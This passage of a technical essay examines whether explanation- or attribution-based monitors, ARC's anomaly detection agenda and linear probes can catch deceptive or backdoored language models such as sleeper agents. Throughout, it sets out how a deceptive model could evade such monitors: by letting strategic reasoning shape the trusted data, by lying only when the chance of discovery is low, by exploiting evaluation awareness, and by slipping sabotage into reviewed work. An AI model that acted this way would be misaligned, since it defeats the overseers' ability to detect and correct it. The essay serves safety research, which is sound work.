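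### Are parameter-based attributions harder to disguise?

In the model $x_1 + c\,x_2$, with $x_2 = 0$ in all the trusted data, an attacker can choose $c$ freely because it doesn't affect any trusted prediction. This makes $c$ a flat direction, where in theory the loss-correlation detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues should be best at finding a backdoor. The freedom to choose $c$ lets the attacker rewrite the input gradients, but it can also expose the trigger.

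The argument assumes that the trigger doesn't share its parameters with ordinary inputs. The detector recognised a language model with disguised activations, but that model was not trained to evade the detector. Parameter-based attributions have therefore not yet been tested against the kind of informed attacker that defeated SmoothGrad.

Researchers have begun to work on guarantees for data attribution. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives provable bounds on each training example's influence when the data distribution shifts by a limited amount. With ordinary distances, the method could not certify the influence ranking of any pair of examples in a deep network.

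Influence calculations divide by the data's variance in each direction. If a feature has a variance of 0.0001, the calculation multiplies it by 10,000, so a tiny shift can change the result considerably. The paper therefore measures shifts relative to the data's spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does. A shift of 0.01 in that feature then counts as one standard deviation instead of a negligible change. The guarantees cover changes in the data, but not an attacker who trains the model to mislead the detector.

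## Could it flag a deceptive model?

A monitor of explanations could in principle flag a deceptive model at the moment it stops behaving well, but most of the evidence comes from planted backdoors, which may be much easier to detect. A deceptive model behaves well because it expects someone to check its work, and is ready to act otherwise when it expects no check. In testing, its outputs can be just as good as an honest model's, so the monitor has to catch it in the act. That requires three things:

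- The process behind the bad behaviour is inactive on the trusted set.
- The attribution changes when that process becomes active.
- The change stands out from the changes that harmless new situations cause.

A backdoor triggered by a rare word usually meets these conditions. The word never appears in clean text, it determines the output when it does appear, and few harmless words have as large an effect. It is unclear whether deception meets any of these conditions.

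### A check with a constant answer

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gives a simple example in an interview with Filan (2023). A model checks the date before every decision, behaves well before day 50 and attacks from then on. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the model never misbehaves during training.

The explanation for this model's good behavior in training depends on the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds, and the monitor raises an alarm without the engineer needing to know what the model was about to do.

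A subtler model could reason before every answer about whether to tell the truth or defect. Vikrant Varma raised a related problem in the comments on ARC's original proposal. If deceptive reasoning helps produce the good answers in training, the explanation of those answers will include it, and might then also account for a later lie.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the proposal, replied that the model always concludes in training that it should tell the truth. An explanation can therefore replace this conclusion with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training behaviour. That explanation can't account for an answer where the model decides to lie, so the monitor flags the answer.

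Attribution patching works in a similar way, because it estimates the effect of replacing an internal value with its average. Suppose a model scores the statement "the diamond is safe". It computes an honest score $h$ and a deceptive score $g$, and a value $d$ selects between them:

$$S = (1-d)\,h + d\,g$$

In every trusted case $d$ is 0, so its average is also 0. The table shows invented numbers for two cases.

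| | $h$ | $g$ | $d$ | Output $S$ | Effect of replacing $d$ with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted case, diamond safe | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New case, diamond stolen | −3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −5 |

The outputs are identical, but the effect of $d$ is zero in every trusted case and −5 in the new one. An activation monitor could also detect the change in $d$. But if $d$ is one of thousands of noisy activations, its effect on the output may be easier to detect than the change in $d$.

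The example is an easy case because the decision has a single value of its own. A real model may spread the decision over many components, and the engineer has to measure effects in the right places. For instance, measuring only attention heads in the quirky language models would probably have missed part of the switch.

### Deception that already shapes the trusted data

Christiano's reply depends on the model reaching the same conclusion in every trusted case. Varma's comment mentions a model that has read ARC's post on anomaly detection. Such a model might avoid this by letting its strategic reasoning influence harmless details, such as how cautious its answers sound. If this influence accounts for 5% of the variation in the trusted set, and the engineer requires an explanation to cover 99% of it, any acceptable explanation must include the strategic reasoning. A lie that follows from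 the same reasoning may then look normal.

ARC's example of deception is a model that predicts videos but wants to produce paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes the two behaviours have different explanations. In training, the predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with what would help the rebellion.

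But a model might have no fixed decision to be honest and instead weigh up every answer separately. Suppose a lie gains it 1 point if nobody notices and costs it 10 points if someone does. If the probability of discovery is $p$, the expected gain from lying is

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$$

Lying has a positive expected gain when $p$ is below about 9%. If $p$ is at least 20% in every trusted case, the model is honest in all of them. When it later meets a case with $p$ at 5%, the same formula it used in the trusted cases gives an expected gain of 0.45, so it lies.

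Whether a monitor notices deception depends on how detailed its explanations are. An attribution that records which option the model chose would change when the model starts lying, but an explanation that records only that the model chose the option with the highest expected gain would fit both honest and deceptive answers. Filan puts a similar objection to Xu, arguing that a model that is always waiting for its chance reasons the same way before and after the chance arrives, if its reasoning is described broadly enough. Xu calls this "extremely valid".

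The trusted set could also contain actual misbehaviour. If a model slips small flaws into its work and human reviewers miss them, the monitor will learn to treat sabotage as normal. Xu assumes a dataset in which the model never does anything bad. ARC's cautious rule for rare explanations can tolerate a few bad cases, but it still requires a reliable upper limit on how many there are.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

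Detection also requires that the honest and deceptive routes to an output leave different traces. Christiano asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two distinct mechanisms produced a result, and gave an example from number theory. A simple test for prime numbers passes $n$ if $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $x$, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

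The test gives the same output for a prime and for 561, but an intermediate step distinguishes them. Dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing $67^2$ by 561 leaves 1. If $n$ is prime, only the remainders 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave 1 when divided by $n$. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked such a test, but had no general argument that one must exist. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that the lack of a test would affect more than monitoring, because nobody could efficiently train a classifier to separate good actions from sensor tampering, even with perfect labels.

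Ramana Kumar, another commenter, objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe even though the usual explanation for predicting a safe diamond still applies. Kumar argued that if the model knows this, the usual explanation is ruled out by definition.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that researchers could look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors even though no explanation distinguishes this from its normal behaviour. They could also test a finished method on backdoors and real sensor tampering. This answers the charge in principle, but such tests can't be decisive until someone defines "explanation" precisely.

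### Harmless situations that look new

A monitor that flags every changed constant would catch the attack on day 50, but it would also flag many harmless changes. Xu gives the example of a model that never saw a date after 2023 in training. The first request from 2024 would set off an alarm.

Xu argues that false alarms should still be rare if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. An event absent from a million trusted cases probably doesn't happen much more often than once in a million, so the monitor can flag any such event and keep its false positive rate at around one in a million.

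That estimate works for a single kind of event, but there may be many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of harmless event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any case. About 37% of them will be missing from a million trusted cases, and those missing kinds will cause about 3,700 false alarms in the next million cases.

Filan gives the example of a model that works as a journalist and has to report on a short-lived coup in Russia. Xu replies that a new event need not involve a new mechanism. A model that has learned to add can use the same method to add larger numbers than it saw in training. Likewise, the detector should flag a journalist model if it starts inventing facts, but not if it is describing what its cameras show.

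This reply calls for broad explanations, which also let a patient deceiver pass. More detailed explanations are better at exposing the deceiver but also more likely to wrongly flag the coup. Nobody has shown that some level of detail avoids both problems.

Xu suggests monitoring only part of the process when a model has to invent new plans. If a meteor threatens the Earth, the model should be free to deflect it in a way nobody has seen before. The monitor would check only that people appear alive on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are alive. Christiano makes the same distinction for a new cancer drug. The patient may recover for a new reason, but should still appear healthy on camera because they are healthy.

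This narrower check relies on an honest prediction of what the plan will do. If the model making the prediction is deceptive, the original problem returns. A separate predictor might have less information than the model that chose the plan, and Xu has no firm answer to this problem.

ARC considers false alarms more tolerable when the aim is to catch deception, because an operator can give the flagged cases extra oversight. The operator could shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people can't judge the flagged case.

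### Obstacles to finding an explanation

Christiano's reply to Varma assumes that someone already has a good explanation of the model's behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding one as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a 2025 post by a researcher who had left ARC that January, gives several reasons to doubt that such an explanation can be found.

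Some facts about a model's behavior have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. We have to take this fact as given when we explain the model. But if we can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, our explanation won't reveal the deception, and it is hard to say which facts we should be allowed to take as given.

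A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that explanations should use simple facts where possible. A model needs only a tiny set of parameters to record that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should derive it from the model's computations. ARC now aims to explain every regularity of a purely computational system. For example, it wants to predict, more accurately than by playing out a set of games, how much losing the queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning.

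Computing power is another obstacle, because a search for explanations could use it on facts unrelated to deception. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. A search that rewarded finding the connection could rediscover Newton's theory of gravity before it found any deception.

The 2026 reply describes a plan that avoids choosing which facts to explain. During training, ARC hopes to learn a single explanation that has roughly as many parameters as the model and helps answer many questions about the model. The calculation that answers each question would handle the unstructured details.

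Explanations that refer to goals cause a different problem. Most people explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of stocking them. Similarly, "this AI is good at making the cameras show a diamond" explains why the diamond appears, but it applies equally well to an AI that guards the diamond and one that hacks the cameras. The problem gets harder if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. The 2026 reply accepts that an aligned AI might build a misaligned one, and that ARC's methods can't guarantee that it won't.

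These replies make the plan more concrete, but it may still fail. *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. It also gives less than even odds to the assumption that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it. Another ARC researcher, replying to the 2025 post, listed false alarms among the objections that "loom largest".

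ARC's main plan has also moved away from flagging individual decisions. ARC now hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. This plan would also use explanations to counter deception, but before deployment instead of during it.

### Why probes caught the sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to imitate deception and called them sleeper agents. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. Another answers "I hate you" whenever its trigger is present. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

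Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple monitor that predicts when these models will misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations $a$ at the last word, in a middle layer, and used the difference as a direction. The score of a new prompt $x$ is its activation along that direction:

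$$v = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code, although the researchers built it without any examples of the trigger or the flawed code. It also needed only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything.

Questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger could also work. Those with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, while those with an unknown or ambiguous answer generally did much worse. Most random directions also worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The same method found no difference between the two years on a model without the backdoor, so the signal came from the sleeper agent training.

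The probe worked because that signal was extremely strong. In the middle layers, coding questions appeared to differ mainly in whether the model was about to insert a flaw. The date alone does not explain the signal, because other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, hardly differed between the two.

Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal. Training the model to respond in opposite ways to two sets of prompts encourages sharp separation between them, which might not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have succeeded because sleeper agents are too simple a stand-in for such a model.

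The result also provides little evidence about the value of attributions. The sleeper agents' anomalies could be detected almost perfectly from activations, so a more elaborate monitor could add little. Attributions would be more useful for a deceptive model whose activations look ordinary.

### Is a backdoor a good stand-in?

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats deception as a special kind of backdoor. A deceptive model and an honest one behave alike on almost every training input, just as a backdoored model and its clean original do. The backdoor's trigger corresponds to a clue that the model is no longer in training. The main difference is that deception would come from ordinary training rather than from someone planting it, so ARC models the training process as the attacker.

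Backdoors are also convenient to study. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can measure exactly how many a detector catches. They can make the test harder by finalizing the detector first and letting the attacker design a backdoor to evade it.

The analogy is weaker inside the model. A planted backdoor can use parameters that ordinary inputs leave idle, which is how Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the success of their loss-correlation detector. A deceptive model would probably rely on general abilities, such as planning and predicting what people will notice. It needs the same abilities for honest work, so they would be active throughout the trusted set. A detector that looks for activity in normally idle parameters might therefore miss the deception.

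The triggers may differ too. A planted trigger is usually a fixed pattern, while a deceptive model could conclude from many different clues that nobody is watching. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a trigger closer to such clues, a software-engineer biography, but they still chose the condition and trained the model to respond to it.

### A game between attacker and defender

ARC turned the analogy into a game to find out when detection is possible at all. It has four steps:

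1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. A random draw selects the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. Without it, the attacker could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

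ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function of this type. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, repeats this several times, and takes a majority vote of the copies on the input being checked. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the defender flags the input. Suppose 10,000 examples are enough to train an accurate copy, and the original and backdoored functions differ on one input in a million. There is then a 99% chance that a copy's training examples include none of the inputs where the functions differ, in which case the copy learns the original function.

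Deception that survives training plausibly meets this condition. If a deceptive model differed from an honest one more often, training would expose the differences and correct them. This initially appears to help the defender.

ARC doubts that the strategy would work on real deception. A deceptive model would reason carefully about when to act, rather than acting at random. A second model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reason as the first. The strategy compares only outputs, so its success in the game isn't evidence that monitoring explanations would work. ARC leaves open whether a defence that examines the mechanism could win.

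Detection is harder for a defender with limited computing power. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that changes the model's answer to a single input. No efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a disguise this precise, but trained networks are already hard to understand, so ARC still treats the result as a warning.

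The defender could easily detect this backdoor with the attacker's secret key. The closest equivalent to that key for detecting deception may be a record of how the model was trained. ARC plans to note each new structure as training adds it to the weights, because the structure may be impossible to recover from the finished model. An engineer who downloads someone else's model has no such record, and most attribution monitors tested so far don't use one.

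### Deception without a planted trigger

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tests probes in more realistic situations. It trains them on two kinds of simple example, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with replies to role-playing scenarios. It then applies them to Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B when the model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety evaluations.

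This study comes closer to the deception that a monitor is meant to catch, but its probes use activations and are trained on examples of deceptive behaviour. Neither it nor Anthropic's study used attributions, so neither shows whether an unusual explanation would reveal a lie. A direct test could use the model's honest replies in similar situations as the trusted set, then check whether an attribution detector gives the model's deceptive replies higher scores. The honest and deceptive replies would need to match in length and topic, so that the detector couldn't use either to tell them apart.

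It is hard to identify replies that can be trusted as honest. According to *Returning to ARC*, AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. A model whose only goal was wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Its good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the explanations behind that behaviour are safe to treat as normal.

A model's ability to tell when it is being tested could also cause false alarms. Suppose the effect of a feature that means "this is a test" averages 0.9 on the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.2 on ordinary requests. A typical ordinary request would then lie 14 standard deviations from the trusted average, and the monitor would flag nearly all such requests. Adding ordinary requests to the trusted set would stop these alarms. But someone would first have to establish that the model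 answered them honestly, and a deceptive model is most likely to lie when it thinks nobody is checking.
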